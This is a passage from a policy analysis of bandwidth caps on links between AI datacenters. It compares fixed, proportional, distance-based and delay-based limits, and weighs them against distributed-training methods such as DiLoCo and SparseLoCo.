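In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan, each exchange of gradients travels once around a 4,800-km network, which takes 24 milliseconds. The switches add about 28 microseconds at each site, or less than a millisecond for all 23 sites. Delay therefore takes up about a tenth of the 250 milliseconds that Epoch AI allows for the whole exchange. It would take up all 250 milliseconds only if the network were 50,000 km long, which is more than the Earth's circumference of about 40,000 km. Overlapping the exchange with computation would allow even more time.

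Delay matters more when training steps are short. If the same run used DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens, each step would last about 0.28 seconds, and waiting 24 milliseconds after every step would lengthen the run by about 9%. Synchronizing once every ten steps would reduce the increase to less than 1%.

Distance matters even less under a cap low enough to slow training. At 1 terabit per second, this model's gradient takes 19 minutes to send, and a detour around the whole planet would add a fifth of a second. A regulator therefore can't relax the cap on long links and rely on distance to help slow training.

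### Which methods tolerate delay

Distance does rule out some other ways of dividing a model. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the calculations within each layer and must combine their results before the next layer can start. Suppose a model has 100 layers and the chips exchange results four times per layer, twice on the way forward and twice on the way back. That makes 400 consecutive exchanges per microbatch, the part of a batch that the chips process at once. At 5 microseconds per exchange, the chips wait 2 milliseconds per microbatch. Over 1,000 km of fiber they would wait 2 seconds, and each training step can include many microbatches.

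Microsoft built its Fairwater datacenters with two stories to shorten the cables between racks, yet it plans to train single models across two of them about 1,100 km apart. It can do both because the methods that need short cables are used only within each site.

Pipeline parallelism tolerates longer delays, because a site can work on the next microbatch while its previous results are still traveling. In a simple pipeline through Epoch AI's 23 sites, the first microbatch spends about 24 milliseconds traveling between sites on the forward pass, and the last one spends about as long on the backward pass, which together add up to about 1% of a 4.8-second step. However, developers often give each site several separate groups of layers, which reduces idle time but makes data cross between sites far more often.

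*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta matches these methods to distance in training runs on 100,000 GPUs. Meta divides its datacenters into zones of closely connected GPUs.

| Method | Where Meta uses it | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism, and two others that need frequent exchanges | Within a zone | Less than 20 microseconds |
| Pipeline parallelism | Between zones, about 5 km | 20–30 microseconds |
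| Data parallelism | Between buildings, tens of kilometers or more | 50 microseconds or more |

Li and colleagues also simulated a run of that size with longer delays between buildings. Raising the delay from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond, equivalent to about 200 km of fiber, made each step 7% longer with data parallelism between buildings and 10% longer with a pipeline. When the network lost 0.02% of its data packets, these penalties grew to 30% and 93%, because the sender had to detect each loss and resend the data. Packet loss between Meta's regions is more than 20 times as high as within a building, so losses on long links may do more harm than the delay itself. Li and colleagues suggest sending some redundant data so that the receiver can repair small losses.

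Delay can also greatly slow data parallelism that is poorly arranged. In another of their simulations, 1,024 GPUs exchanged gradients in one large ring that included the long links, and a delay of 1 millisecond made each step several times as long. Each GPU passed on only a small piece of data at a time, so delay took up most of the exchange time. Developers can avoid this by averaging gradients within each site first, then between sites.

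The best method also depends on the model. Li and colleagues found that for a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts, a pipeline between two clusters was 49% faster than data parallelism when the connection was very restricted. Adding experts increases the gradient data but not the data that passes through a pipeline. Data parallelism was faster with dense models and large batches.

### Training runs over real distances

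The clearest measurement comes from NVIDIA, which trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart, with a round-trip delay of 21 milliseconds. The run reached over 96% of the speed of the same number of GPUs at one site, and chip utilization fell from 51% to 49%. NVIDIA was promoting its training software, and the run used less than a thousandth of the GPUs in Epoch AI's example. Still, the run lost little speed at half the 43-millisecond round trip across the United States, which Patel and colleagues thought in 2024 would be hard to overcome in standard synchronized training.

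Other developers have disclosed less about their results.

| Training run or network | Distance | Method between sites | Published efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, 340 billion parameters | About 1,000 km | Data parallelism | 96% of one site |
| Meta, Llama 4 and later | About 10 km | Data parallelism | "High GPU utilization" |
| Google, first Gemini | Several sites, distance undisclosed | Data parallelism | None |
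| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Nearby buildings | Data parallelism | None |
| Microsoft, Fairwater | About 1,100 km | Undisclosed | None |

Lockwood, who collects public information about such runs, writes that Google trained the first Gemini on groups of 4,096 chips. Each group held one copy of the model, and Google synchronized the groups within and between datacenters. Lockwood also quotes a Microsoft executive saying the company's network between AI datacenters supports up to 400 terabits per second. That is more than the 240 each link in the 10-gigawatt run needs with full overlap, but the 400 may be for the whole network rather than a single connection.

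To study longer distances, Meta placed up to 500 km of spooled fiber between two clusters of H100s. The time to complete an exchange generally rose in proportion to distance, and large transfers kept more of their speed than small ones. The largest exchanges needed manual tuning beyond 100 km. These tests and NVIDIA's run suggest that distance is mostly an engineering problem, at least up to about 1,000 km. Nobody appears to have published measurements from a full-scale run across a continent.

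### Opposite reasons for varying the cap

Ordinary cloud services are a reason to allow more bandwidth over short distances. Operators keep copies of important data at two or more sites, so that a fire or power failure at one doesn't interrupt the service. Some databases confirm a change only after the second site has stored it. At 100 km, the round trip takes about 1 millisecond, so a database can make at most about 1,000 changes per second when each must wait for the one before. At 1,000 km, it can make about 100. Operators therefore prefer to keep these copies close together, and a strict cap on short links would restrict this copying.

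The risk of evasion is a reason to set a stricter limit for nearby sites. Two nearby sites may be one facility that its owner has divided on paper to get around the per-site compute cap. Sites a few kilometers apart can also use a wider range of training methods than distant ones, which helps a developer whose sites are each too small to hold the whole model.

Cost is a weak reason to leave long links unrestricted, because they cost little compared with the sites they connect. Epoch AI estimates that burying fiber costs about $53,000 per kilometer, and that 120 pairs of fibers add another $6,700 per kilometer. At those prices, a link of 6 petabits per second would cost about $0.6 million over 10 km, $6 million over 100 km and $60 million over 1,000 km, excluding the switches. Two average sites in the plan would cost about $7.8 billion to build, so even the 1,000 km link would add less than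 1%. Some of Microsoft's network runs on fiber that Microsoft says it had acquired years earlier, which must have been cheaper than burying new fiber. Permits for building across state lines may be a bigger obstacle than cost, but they delay construction only once and don't restrict the link afterward.

### Distance bands

A rule with distance bands sets a different cap for each range of distances, such as 10 terabits per second for links up to 100 km and 1 terabit per second for longer ones. The 10-gigawatt run needs 2.4 terabits per second on each link if it synchronizes every 100 steps. Under these caps, one long link in the ring would make the whole run take 2.4 times as long, because every site waits for the slowest exchange.

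A developer can avoid this by placing 23 sites in a line, each 100 km from the next. Each site adds its gradient to the sum it receives and passes the result to the next site. The total then travels back along the line, so every link still carries one gradient in each direction. The line is 2,200 km long, but no link is longer than 100 km, and the run proceeds at full speed.

Reversing the bands would work no better. If short links are limited to 1 terabit per second and long ones to 10, the developer only has to keep neighboring sites more than 100 km apart to get the higher limit. Neighboring sites in Epoch AI's plan are already about 210 km apart on average, and the extra delay would have almost no effect.

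Distance bands would mostly reward developers for moving their sites, though land and power constraints would sometimes keep them from choosing the most convenient distances. The bands would also complicate a cap on each site's total traffic, which is harder to evade than separate caps on each link. The regulator would need one total for nearby traffic and another for distant traffic, and inspectors would have to check where all the data went.

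### Counting nearby sites as one

The regulator could instead treat all sites within a set radius as a single site under the compute cap. An owner would then gain nothing by dividing a campus on paper. Links within the radius could be unlimited, which would allow owners to copy data between nearby sites.

The radius determines how Google's sites in Iowa and Nebraska would be counted. Patel and colleagues describe three sites about 15 miles (24 km) apart and another about 50 miles (80 km) away, and expected the four to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. With a 50 km radius, the first three would count as one site and the fourth as another, while all four would count as one with a 100 km radius.

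Unlimited short links create a loophole, though. Suppose sites A and B are 90 km apart, B and C are 90 km apart, and A and C are 180 km apart. If links are unlimited within a radius of 100 km, A and C count as separate sites, but they can exchange any amount of data through B. Longer chains could cross a continent. To close the loophole, the rule has to count any chain of sites joined by unlimited links as one site, as Executive Order 14110 did with machines in a datacenter.

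Distance is then no longer essential to the rule. An owner can join several sites with unlimited links and accept one compute cap for all of them, or keep them separate and accept a link cap on each. The radius is still useful as a presumption. If one company has two sites within, say, 50 km of each other, inspectors could count them as one unless the company shows that no unlimited link connects them.

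Competing companies often build near each other, and applying the radius to everybody would make them share one compute cap. The rule could also restrict inference around large cities. Exempting separate owners would fix this but would encourage developers to set up shell companies or rent capacity from several landlords.

A radius rule can't replace the link cap either. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometers, enough room for roughly 900 sites more than 100 km apart. Even with a radius of 500 km, about 37 sites would fit, and the 10-gigawatt run needs only 23 sites.

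### Requiring a minimum delay

A third approach is to require data leaving a site to take at least a certain time to arrive. An operator could comply by storing the data briefly or sending it through a long spool of fiber.

A minimum delay would do little to restrain training. The table gives its effect on the 10-gigawatt run if the chips wait during every exchange. In the ring, data has to cross between sites up to 22 times, with the minimum delay each time. If every site has a direct link to every other, two crossings are enough, one to add up the gradients and one to return the total.

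| Minimum delay per crossing | Ring, every step | Direct links, every step | Direct links, every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 5% longer | 0.4% longer | 0.004% longer |
| 100 milliseconds | 46% longer | 4% longer | 0.04% longer |
| 1 second | 5.6 times as long | 42% longer | 0.4% longer |

User-facing services would degrade at much shorter delays than training would. A draft policy, the Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市推进算力基础设施高质量发展的若干措施*, defines services that need very low delay as those requiring less than 10 milliseconds. A minimum delay of 10 milliseconds would exclude all of these and barely affect training. At 100 milliseconds, someone reading a chatbot's answer might not notice, but voice conversations and online games would become awkward. At 200 milliseconds per round trip, an AI system that consulted 50 outside services one after another would wait an extra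 10 seconds. A delay of one second would make many interactive services unpleasant to use, but training that synchronizes every 100 steps would lose less than half a percent.

Limiting the rule to traffic between AI sites would spare most users, but it would still slow databases that wait for a second copy of the data to be saved before they continue. Operators could also get around the rule by sending traffic through an ordinary server.

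Delay can reduce bandwidth indirectly. Li and colleagues explain that one common network card, when it spreads packets over several routes, can have at most about 2 megabytes in transit per connection. With a delay of 1 millisecond, that limits each connection to 16 gigabits per second. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the limit would be 0.16 gigabits per second. But operators could open more connections or buy cards with more memory, so a regulator who wants less data to cross a link should cap the data directly.

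A minimum delay could be useful where the compute cap is so low that no single site can hold a whole model. The developer would then have to divide each copy between sites, and even a few milliseconds of delay would make tensor parallelism between them impractical, though pipeline parallelism would still work. But the sites in the 10-gigawatt example are large enough to hold a full copy each and do their delay-sensitive work locally.

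### China's delay targets

China already has standards for the delay between datacenters, though their purpose is to make connections faster. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and five other bodies, set national targets for 2025. Delay between datacenter clusters at the national computing hubs was generally to be no more than 1.5 times the theoretical delay. The plan aimed for 65% compliance in 2023, 75% in 2024 and 80% in 2025.

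The theoretical delay is the time light in fiber would take to cover the distance between two sites. The Chinese text, *算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划* (2023), specifies road distance, which officials can look up on a map without knowing the cable's route. For clusters 1,000 km apart by road, the theoretical delay is about 5 milliseconds and the target is 7.5. NVIDIA's link between Chicago and Ashburn, at about 10.5 milliseconds each way, would probably have missed that target.

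For shorter distances, the plan uses fixed numbers. Delay between important computing facilities should be no more than 1 millisecond within a city and 5 milliseconds within a hub. Later policies also use fixed numbers. *Superfast Computing Planned for Urban AI* (Lin, 2025) reports a national plan for delays below 1 millisecond between larger computing centers in the same metropolitan area. Sichuan's plan, reproduced by the news site Laoyaoba, aims for less than 3 milliseconds between cities in the province and less than 18 milliseconds to hubs elsewhere in the country.

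These standards show that a government can write a rule that adjusts for distance, but they limit delay rather than bandwidth. A maximum delay is also easier to enforce than a minimum. A short measured delay proves that two sites are close together, because no signal can travel faster than light, but a long one proves very little, since Meta's fiber spools can make neighboring clusters appear 500 km apart. If a link cap gave distant sites a larger allowance, an operator could add fiber until the measured delay was long enough to qualify, so inspectors would have to rely on maps and site visits.

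## How each form holds up as sites, models and methods change

A cap gets tighter when the bandwidth a run needs grows faster than the bandwidth the cap allows. The table below shows the effect of changing one thing at a time in the 10-gigawatt example. It uses the earlier result that the bandwidth a run needs grows as about the 0.75 power of its computing power. The proportional limit is based on operations per second. The mixed limit starts out half fixed and half proportional, with no ceiling.

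| Change | Bandwidth needed per link | Fixed limit | Proportional limit | Mixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, from larger sites | 5.6 times as much | 5.6 times tighter | 1.8 times looser | almost unchanged |
| Ten times the compute, from more sites of the same size | 5.6 times as much | 5.6 times tighter | 5.6 times tighter | 5.6 times tighter |
| Same run, split over ten times as many sites | unchanged | unchanged | 10 times tighter | 1.8 times tighter |
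| Chips three times as fast at the same sites | 2.3 times as much | 2.3 times tighter | 1.3 times looser | 1.1 times tighter |
| Same training over twice the time, with half the chips at each site | half as much | 2 times looser | unchanged | 1.5 times looser |
| A mixture of experts that uses 1/18 of its parameters per token, instead of a dense model | 18 times as much | 18 times tighter | 18 times tighter | 18 times tighter |
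| Methods that cut communication a hundredfold | a hundredth | 100 times looser | 100 times looser | 100 times looser |

If a cap already makes a run take twice as long as it would at full speed, a cap 5.6 times tighter makes it take about 11 times as long. A distance-dependent cap behaves like the fixed limit throughout, unless the developer moves the sites. A limit per megawatt also behaves like the fixed limit when operators install faster chips that draw the same power.

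### Larger sites, more sites and sparser models

When sites grow tenfold, the mixed limit comes closest to matching the requirement. Its allowance grows 5.5 times, while the bandwidth a run needs grows about 5.6 times. The match is partly luck, because at a hundred times the original size the run needs 32 times the bandwidth and the mixed limit allows 50 times. The exponent of 0.75 used to estimate the requirement is also uncertain.

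Once every site reaches the per-site compute cap, a developer who wants more compute has to add sites, and all the forms tighten equally.

Switching to mixture-of-experts models also tightens every form of limit equally. The model in the 10-gigawatt example uses one parameter in 18 for each token. If developers moved to models that use one in 36, the requirement would double again. A proportional limit can't adjust for this choice, because neither a site's chips nor its power use reflects it. A developer facing a tight cap could go back to a dense model, but it would probably be somewhat worse for the same computing power.

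The largest change in the table comes from training methods, and experiments on smaller models suggest that a hundredfold saving is realistic.

### DiLoCo and its successors

In DiLoCo, sites that have trained separately for H steps average how far each parameter has moved since the last exchange and apply that average to the shared model as if it were a gradient. Each update also includes part of the earlier ones, a technique called momentum. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) write in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that momentum greatly improves quality compared with simply averaging the copies.

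According to Epoch AI, the original DiLoCo experiments used up to 500 steps between exchanges of updates with only a small loss of quality. Prime Intellect later used the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet. Its participants synchronized every 100 steps and sent 8 bits per parameter. They alternated between about 38 minutes of computing and about 7 minutes of exchanging updates.

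Model copies that train separately drift apart, and training becomes less efficient as the number of copies grows. Epoch AI calculates, from the results of Charles and colleagues, that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. Extending the trend, it estimates that 10,000 copies would need about six times as much compute as one. On the same trend, 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much and 230 sites about 2.9 times. A per-site compute cap would therefore make DiLoCo less efficient by forcing a developer to use more copies, however fast the links are. The loss of efficiency is probably smaller for very large models, since Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo compares better with ordinary training as models grow.

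Streaming DiLoCo reduces the bursts of traffic. The sites exchange a few layers at a time, keep training while the data travels, and send only 4 bits per parameter. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* compares it with ordinary data parallelism, using two copies of a 1-billion-parameter model and 250 billion tokens. Both runs reached the same loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), but the ordinary run exchanged 4,418 terabytes and the streaming run 11. That is a 400-fold reduction, as expected from exchanging data every 100 steps and sending a quarter of the bits. By the paper's calculations, the ordinary run would take 1,097 hours over a link of 1 gigabit per second and the streaming run 8.75 hours, compared with 6.75 hours for either with unlimited bandwidth.

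The largest model in those experiments had 4 billion parameters. With 100 steps between exchanges, the smallest models did slightly worse than under ordinary training, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

Both earlier versions of DiLoCo make every site wait for the slowest one. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each site sends pieces of its model to a central program, the syncer, which waits briefly, combines whatever has arrived, and sends the result back. A site that fails or falls behind misses that round and catches up later.

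Douillard and colleagues trained models with up to 9 billion parameters this way, using eight copies. The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0 on text tests, compared with 67.8 for ordinary training, and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 56.2. Mixture-of-experts models also scored about the same as they did with ordinary training. A small model did slightly worse with 16 copies. In an earlier study by Acker and colleagues, their version of DiLoCo produced worse models than ordinary training, so matching ordinary training may depend on careful tuning.

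In a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps, training across two datacenters at 90% utilization needs 104 gigabits per second with ordinary data parallelism. Decoupled DiLoCo needs 1.7 gigabits per second, about 60 times less. If the sites also compress their updates to 4 bits, it needs 0.43, about 240 times less than ordinary data parallelism.

Douillard and colleagues also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips spread across four US regions. Training was about as fast as with all the chips in one datacenter. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 times slower, but they call this comparison somewhat contrived because a developer planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

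Decoupled DiLoCo does not require sites to train in lock-step, which matters as much for a link cap as the bandwidth saved. In the ring of 23 sites, one slow link delays every site. With Decoupled DiLoCo, a slow link mainly reduces its own site's contribution, so a developer could include a few badly connected sites without slowing the rest. Sites can also join for part of a run. A new site must receive about three times the model's size in data to catch up, but the others keep training in the meantime.

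Compression by rounding has a limit. In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model, sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 raised the loss by only 0.09%, but 2 bits raised it by 32% and 1 bit by 83%. Covenant-72B is evidence that this limit does not set a minimum bandwidth for training.

### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a changing group of participants trained a dense 72-billion-parameter model over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant had at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, and they synchronized every 30 steps.

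Their compression method, SparseLoCo, works as follows:

1. Each participant divides its update into blocks of 4,096 values.
2. It sends only the 64 largest values in each block, using 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position.
3. It saves what it left out and adds most of that to its next update, so small changes that persist eventually get through.

*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that participants also used the method to train models with up to 8 billion parameters.

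Lidin and colleagues say the method compresses updates more than 146-fold. That figure seems to assume a comparison with 32-bit numbers, so the factor would be about 73 compared with 16-bit numbers. Because participants also exchange updates only once every 30 steps, each would send about 2,200 times less data than if it uploaded a full 16-bit gradient at every step.

The saving is much smaller for received data. Each participant sends about 16 gigabits per round but downloads the updates of up to 19 others, about 300 gigabits. Downloading one full averaged gradient at every step would take about 115 times as much data, but this advantage shrinks as the number of participants grows. Averaged over a whole round, the traffic is about 12 megabits per second out and 240 in.

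A generous limit on incoming data and a strict one on outgoing data would suit model loading, but the drawback is that they would also suit this method of training. If the 10-gigawatt run used the method at its 23 sites, each site would send about 110 gigabits per second and receive 2.4 terabits per second. A limit of 190 gigabits per second on outgoing data alone would not slow the run. The same limit on incoming data would make it take nearly 13 times as long, about the same as training at the largest site alone, unless the developer found a way to compress the combined update as well.

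The participants exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's commercial storage service, and Decoupled DiLoCo's syncer runs on ordinary processors without accelerators. A cap that covered only direct traffic between AI sites could miss both systems, although neither team was trying to avoid a link cap.

The quality results are encouraging but loosely controlled, because nobody trained the same 72-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way for comparison. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 67.1, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 65.5 for K2, another model of similar size. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6, below Llama 2's 84.3 and K2's 82.9. Llama 2 had nearly twice as much training data but dates from 2023, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models also differ in the kind of data and the training recipe.

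Lidin and colleagues' figure for communication time is harder to accept. They report 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of computing, assuming links of at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, sending 16 gigabits would take over two minutes and receiving 300 gigabits would take ten minutes. The real links may have been faster, or some of the transfer may have happened outside the 70 seconds. The reported data savings are therefore better evidence than the reported link speeds.

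### How far these results are from frontier scale

| Method | Largest model trained | Steps between exchanges | Saving in data or bandwidth | Quality compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, as used for INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 100 | about 200-fold (calculated) | Some loss, growing with the number of copies |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 4 billion | 100 | 400-fold (reported for 1 billion) | Equal at 1 billion |
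| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | 24 | 60- to 240-fold (simulated for 5 billion) | About equal up to 9 billion |
| SparseLoCo, as used for Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 30 | 2,200-fold out, 115-fold in (calculated) | Close to similar models, without a controlled test |

None of these runs was at frontier scale. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations to train. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed decentralized runs, which were similar in size to Covenant-72B, used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models of the time. The 10-gigawatt run would use 100,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and its model would have 1,000 times as many parameters.

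Some of the larger figures in these papers come from simulations. *Streaming DiLoCo* gives bandwidth requirements for models of 10 and 100 billion parameters but trained neither. Douillard and colleagues report that splitting 1.2 million failure-prone chips into eight groups would keep 88% of their capacity in useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training. They simulated those failures while training on roughly a thousand real chips.

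Extending the results to frontier models is therefore a forecast, but it seems reasonable because several teams got large savings with different techniques and quality held up better as models grew. It is less certain that the results extend to more sites. The best results come from using 2 to 20 copies, so they apply fairly well to the 23 sites of the 10-gigawatt run but not to a run split over hundreds.

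### Detecting DiLoCo on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested DiLoCo against their own limit by training their 8-billion-parameter Llama model first in the ordinary way and then with 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic between the servers fell about a hundredfold, from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes.

The monitor still detected the training because the spikes at each exchange were far above its alarm threshold of 1 megabyte per second. If that threshold were a hard limit, sending this model's update once at 16 bits would take more than four hours.

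A hundredfold saving was not enough to hide training under a limit that strict. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested only plain DiLoCo, whose bursts are the easiest part to detect. They did not try streaming, which spreads the same data over time, or compression, which shrinks it, and they warn that further advances might allow training below their limit. The result is also weak evidence about links between large sites, where lawful traffic is measured in gigabits per second and a burst of 200 megabytes per second would not stand out.

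### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Most of the computation is ordinary inference to generate the attempts. The sites that generate them need a recent copy of the model and send back text, but they don't have to exchange gradients with other sites.

The copy can also be slightly out of date. Epoch AI explains that in asynchronous reinforcement learning, the version that generates attempts is often two to five steps behind the one in training. Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with over 800 nodes generating attempts. Generation took about four times as much compute as training, partly because the system discarded groups of attempts the model could not learn from. At that ratio, four fifths of a project's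 chips could be at sites that never exchange gradients.

These sites need a lot of incoming data because each new version of the model has to reach them. Epoch AI gives no bandwidth figure for INTELLECT-2's weight updates, but bandwidth can be estimated from a model's size. The table assumes that each training step takes ten minutes and that the generating sites receive a new 16-bit copy of the model every three steps.

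| Parameters | Size of one copy | Bandwidth into each site |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion (INTELLECT-2) | 0.5 Tb | 0.3 Gb/s |
| 405 billion (Llama 3.1) | 6.5 Tb | 3.6 Gb/s |
| 6 trillion (Lucid Computing's deployed model) | 96 Tb | 53 Gb/s |
| 72 trillion (10-gigawatt example) | 1,150 Tb | 640 Gb/s |

Even the largest figure is about 1/375 of the 240 terabits per second needed to exchange gradients at every step. Sending a copy of the 72-trillion-parameter model at 190 gigabits per second would take about 1.7 hours, so a site could receive 14 new versions a day.

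Under a proportional limit, loading any model takes longest at small sites. At Lucid's rate of 14 megabits per second per accelerator, a site with 161,000 GPUs could receive this model in under nine minutes, while one with 1,000 would take most of a day.

Restricting how often a site may load a model would be more effective. Scher and Thiergart proposed opening a fast connection perhaps once every 48 hours, which would allow a generating site only 50 new versions in a 100-day run. Operators of inference services could accept this limit because they rarely change their models.

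The more of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, the more this weakens a link cap. A developer still needs a pretrained model to start from, and a cap can slow the training of a new one. In Transformer's 2025 article, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI cautioned that researchers understood reinforcement learning less well than pretraining. Prime Intellect trained its larger follow-up, INTELLECT-3, on a centralized cluster, so using a single site may still be easier for a developer who has one.

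### Fine-tuning a small share of the weights

Fine-tuning adapts a finished model with further training. A common version, LoRA, freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of new ones. Every site already has the frozen parameters, so the sites exchange gradients only for the new ones. If the new parameters amount to 1% of the model, each exchange is 100 times smaller, before any reduction from DiLoCo or compression.

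For Llama 3.1 405B, the exchange would shrink from 810 gigabytes to 8.1 gigabytes. Sending it would take 18 hours instead of 75 days at Scher and Thiergart's 1 megabit per second, and about a minute at 1 gigabit per second. A link cap designed to slow pretraining would hardly affect this kind of work between large sites.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether developers could also pretrain a model with LoRA. If that worked well, the bandwidth formula would have to use the number of trained parameters instead of N, and the bandwidth requirement would fall accordingly.

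### A tripled cost and a 350-fold slowdown

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates from a simulation that large-scale training would still be feasible with consumer-grade bandwidth, but would cost about three times as much as centralized training. Lucid Computing, by contrast, claims that limits on pods would slow a prohibited run at least 350-fold.

Much of the gap comes from the model's size relative to each pod's memory. The prohibited model in Lucid's example is too large for one rack, so the developer has to use a pipeline and can't save anything by synchronizing less often. A group of chips that can hold a full copy of the model can train alone for many steps and then send a compressed update. Much of Lucid's figure also comes from its random routing.

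The two numbers also measure different things. The slowdown is how much longer the same chips take with the cap than without it, while the cost estimate assumes the developer buys more chips to make up for lost efficiency. Under that assumption, a method that wastes two thirds of its computing power can still finish on time.

Large sites avoid most of Lucid's slowdown because each can hold a full copy of the model. On Lucid's memory figures, the developer in the 10-gigawatt example would have to split each copy between sites only if compute were capped below about 1,400 GPUs per site.

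### Growth against better methods

A fixed limit becomes tighter as training runs grow and looser as better methods reduce the bandwidth they need. Epoch AI reports that the compute used in frontier training has recently grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, the required bandwidth grows about 3.3-fold a year, so nearly four years of growth would cancel a hundredfold reduction from better methods. By then, a fixed limit that the reduction had made too loose would be as tight as it was originally.

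Under a proportional limit, growth would cancel the saving only if the sites stayed the same size. If they grew as fast as the training runs, their allowances would grow fivefold a year while the requirement grew 3.3-fold. After those four years, the limit would be about 460 times looser than at the start. A per-site compute cap would prevent this unless the government kept raising it.

A cap that scales with site size can therefore adjust for growth in lawful traffic and for much of the effect of larger sites or faster chips. It can't adjust for more sites, a switch to mixtures of experts, or a method that needs less data, because none of these changes what an inspector counts at a site. If a method needed a hundred times less data, a regulator would have to cut the rate r by the same factor as the fixed number W to restore the original slowdown.

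The regulator may not have room to make such a cut. Lucid's rate of 14 megabits per second per accelerator is only about 20 times what its text traffic needs and about twice what it allows for images. If the regulator cut the rate twentyfold after a hundredfold saving, the cap would still be five times looser than before, and sites could serve little besides text.

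## Choosing a form under uncertainty

A regulator who could foresee how large sites will become and how developers will train on them could set either a fixed or a proportional limit at the right level. The choice between them matters because the forecasts will be wrong. Economists have studied the same problem for pollution limits since the 1970s, and a simple condition from their work also applies to link caps.

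### Limits that follow an index

Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), compared two orders a planner can give a producer whose costs are uncertain. The planner can fix the quantity, or fix a price and let the producer choose the quantity. With perfect information, both orders lead to the same result. Under uncertainty, fixing the quantity works better when benefits curve more sharply than costs near the target. One of his examples is the level of pollution that just makes a river unfit for swimming, where a small miss matters a great deal. An ideal order would state a different quantity for every circumstance, but Weitzman thought this infeasible because such an order is expensive to draw up and hard to understand, and often only the producer knows which circumstances apply.

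An indexed limit is a compromise that adjusts to one circumstance the regulator can measure. Ellerman and Sue Wing (2003), in *Absolute vs. Intensity-Based Emission Caps*, compared a cap on a country's total carbon emissions with an intensity cap, which allows a certain amount of emissions per unit of GDP. They simulated Germany in 2010 under both caps, which they set to have the same effect if the economy grew as forecast.

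| German growth | Absolute cap: emissions, carbon price | Intensity cap: emissions, carbon price |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% a year | 215 million tons, $324 | 255 million tons, $173 |
| 2.4% a year (forecast) | 215 million tons, $148 | 215 million tons, $148 |
| 0.7% a year | 215 million tons, $0 | 171 million tons, $122 |

An absolute emissions cap keeps emissions steady but lets costs vary, while an intensity cap, which limits emissions per unit of output, does roughly the reverse. When growth is slow, the intensity cap is stricter. Similarly, a proportional link cap allows less than a fixed one if sites turn out smaller than the regulator expected.

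### The condition

Let L be the ideal limit, the cap a regulator would choose for a site if it knew everything about the site's chips, its lawful traffic and current training methods. Let x be the site's computing power. Suppose the harm from a wrong cap grows with the square of the error, so a cap that is 20 Gb/s too high or too low does four times as much harm as one that is off by 10 Gb/s.

The best fixed limit is then the average of L, and its expected loss is the variance of L, written σ_L². A proportional limit with the same average has the rate r = (average L) / (average x). Its expected loss is

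σ_L² + r²σ_x² − 2rρσ_xσ_L.

Here σ_x and σ_L are standard deviations, which measure how far x and L typically stray from their averages, and ρ is the correlation between them, from −1 to 1. The middle term is the error that swings in x add to the cap. The last term is the error that the index removes, so the proportional limit wins when the last term is larger than the middle one. Dividing each standard deviation by its average gives the coefficients of variation, v_x and v_L, and the condition becomes

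ρ > ½ × (v_x / v_L).

Newell and Pizer (2008), in *Indexed regulation*, give essentially this condition for choosing between indexed and fixed quantities. Sue Wing, Ellerman and Song (2006), in *Absolute vs. Intensity Limits for CO2 Emission Control*, derive a closely related condition for countries that want their required cuts to stay near what they expected.

A regulator can also combine the two forms. Ellerman and Sue Wing proposed a cap that gives a weight η to the indexed part and 1 − η to the fixed part. For link caps this is

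W = (1 − η) × (average L) + η × r × x.

With squared losses, the best weight on the proportional limit is η = ρ × v_L / v_x, which reduces the loss to (1 − ρ²) × σ_L². The proportional limit therefore beats the fixed one exactly when this weight is greater than 1/2.

The numbers below are invented. In each case, x averages 100,000 H100-equivalents with a standard deviation of 40,000, the ideal limit averages 100 Gb/s, and r is 1 Mb/s per H100-equivalent. The typical error is the square root of the expected loss.

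| | Mainly hardware uncertain | Methods uncertain too | Better methods come with more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of L | 40 Gb/s | 80 Gb/s | 60 Gb/s |
| Correlation ρ | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| ρ must exceed | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Typical error, fixed | 40 Gb/s | 80 Gb/s | 60 Gb/s |
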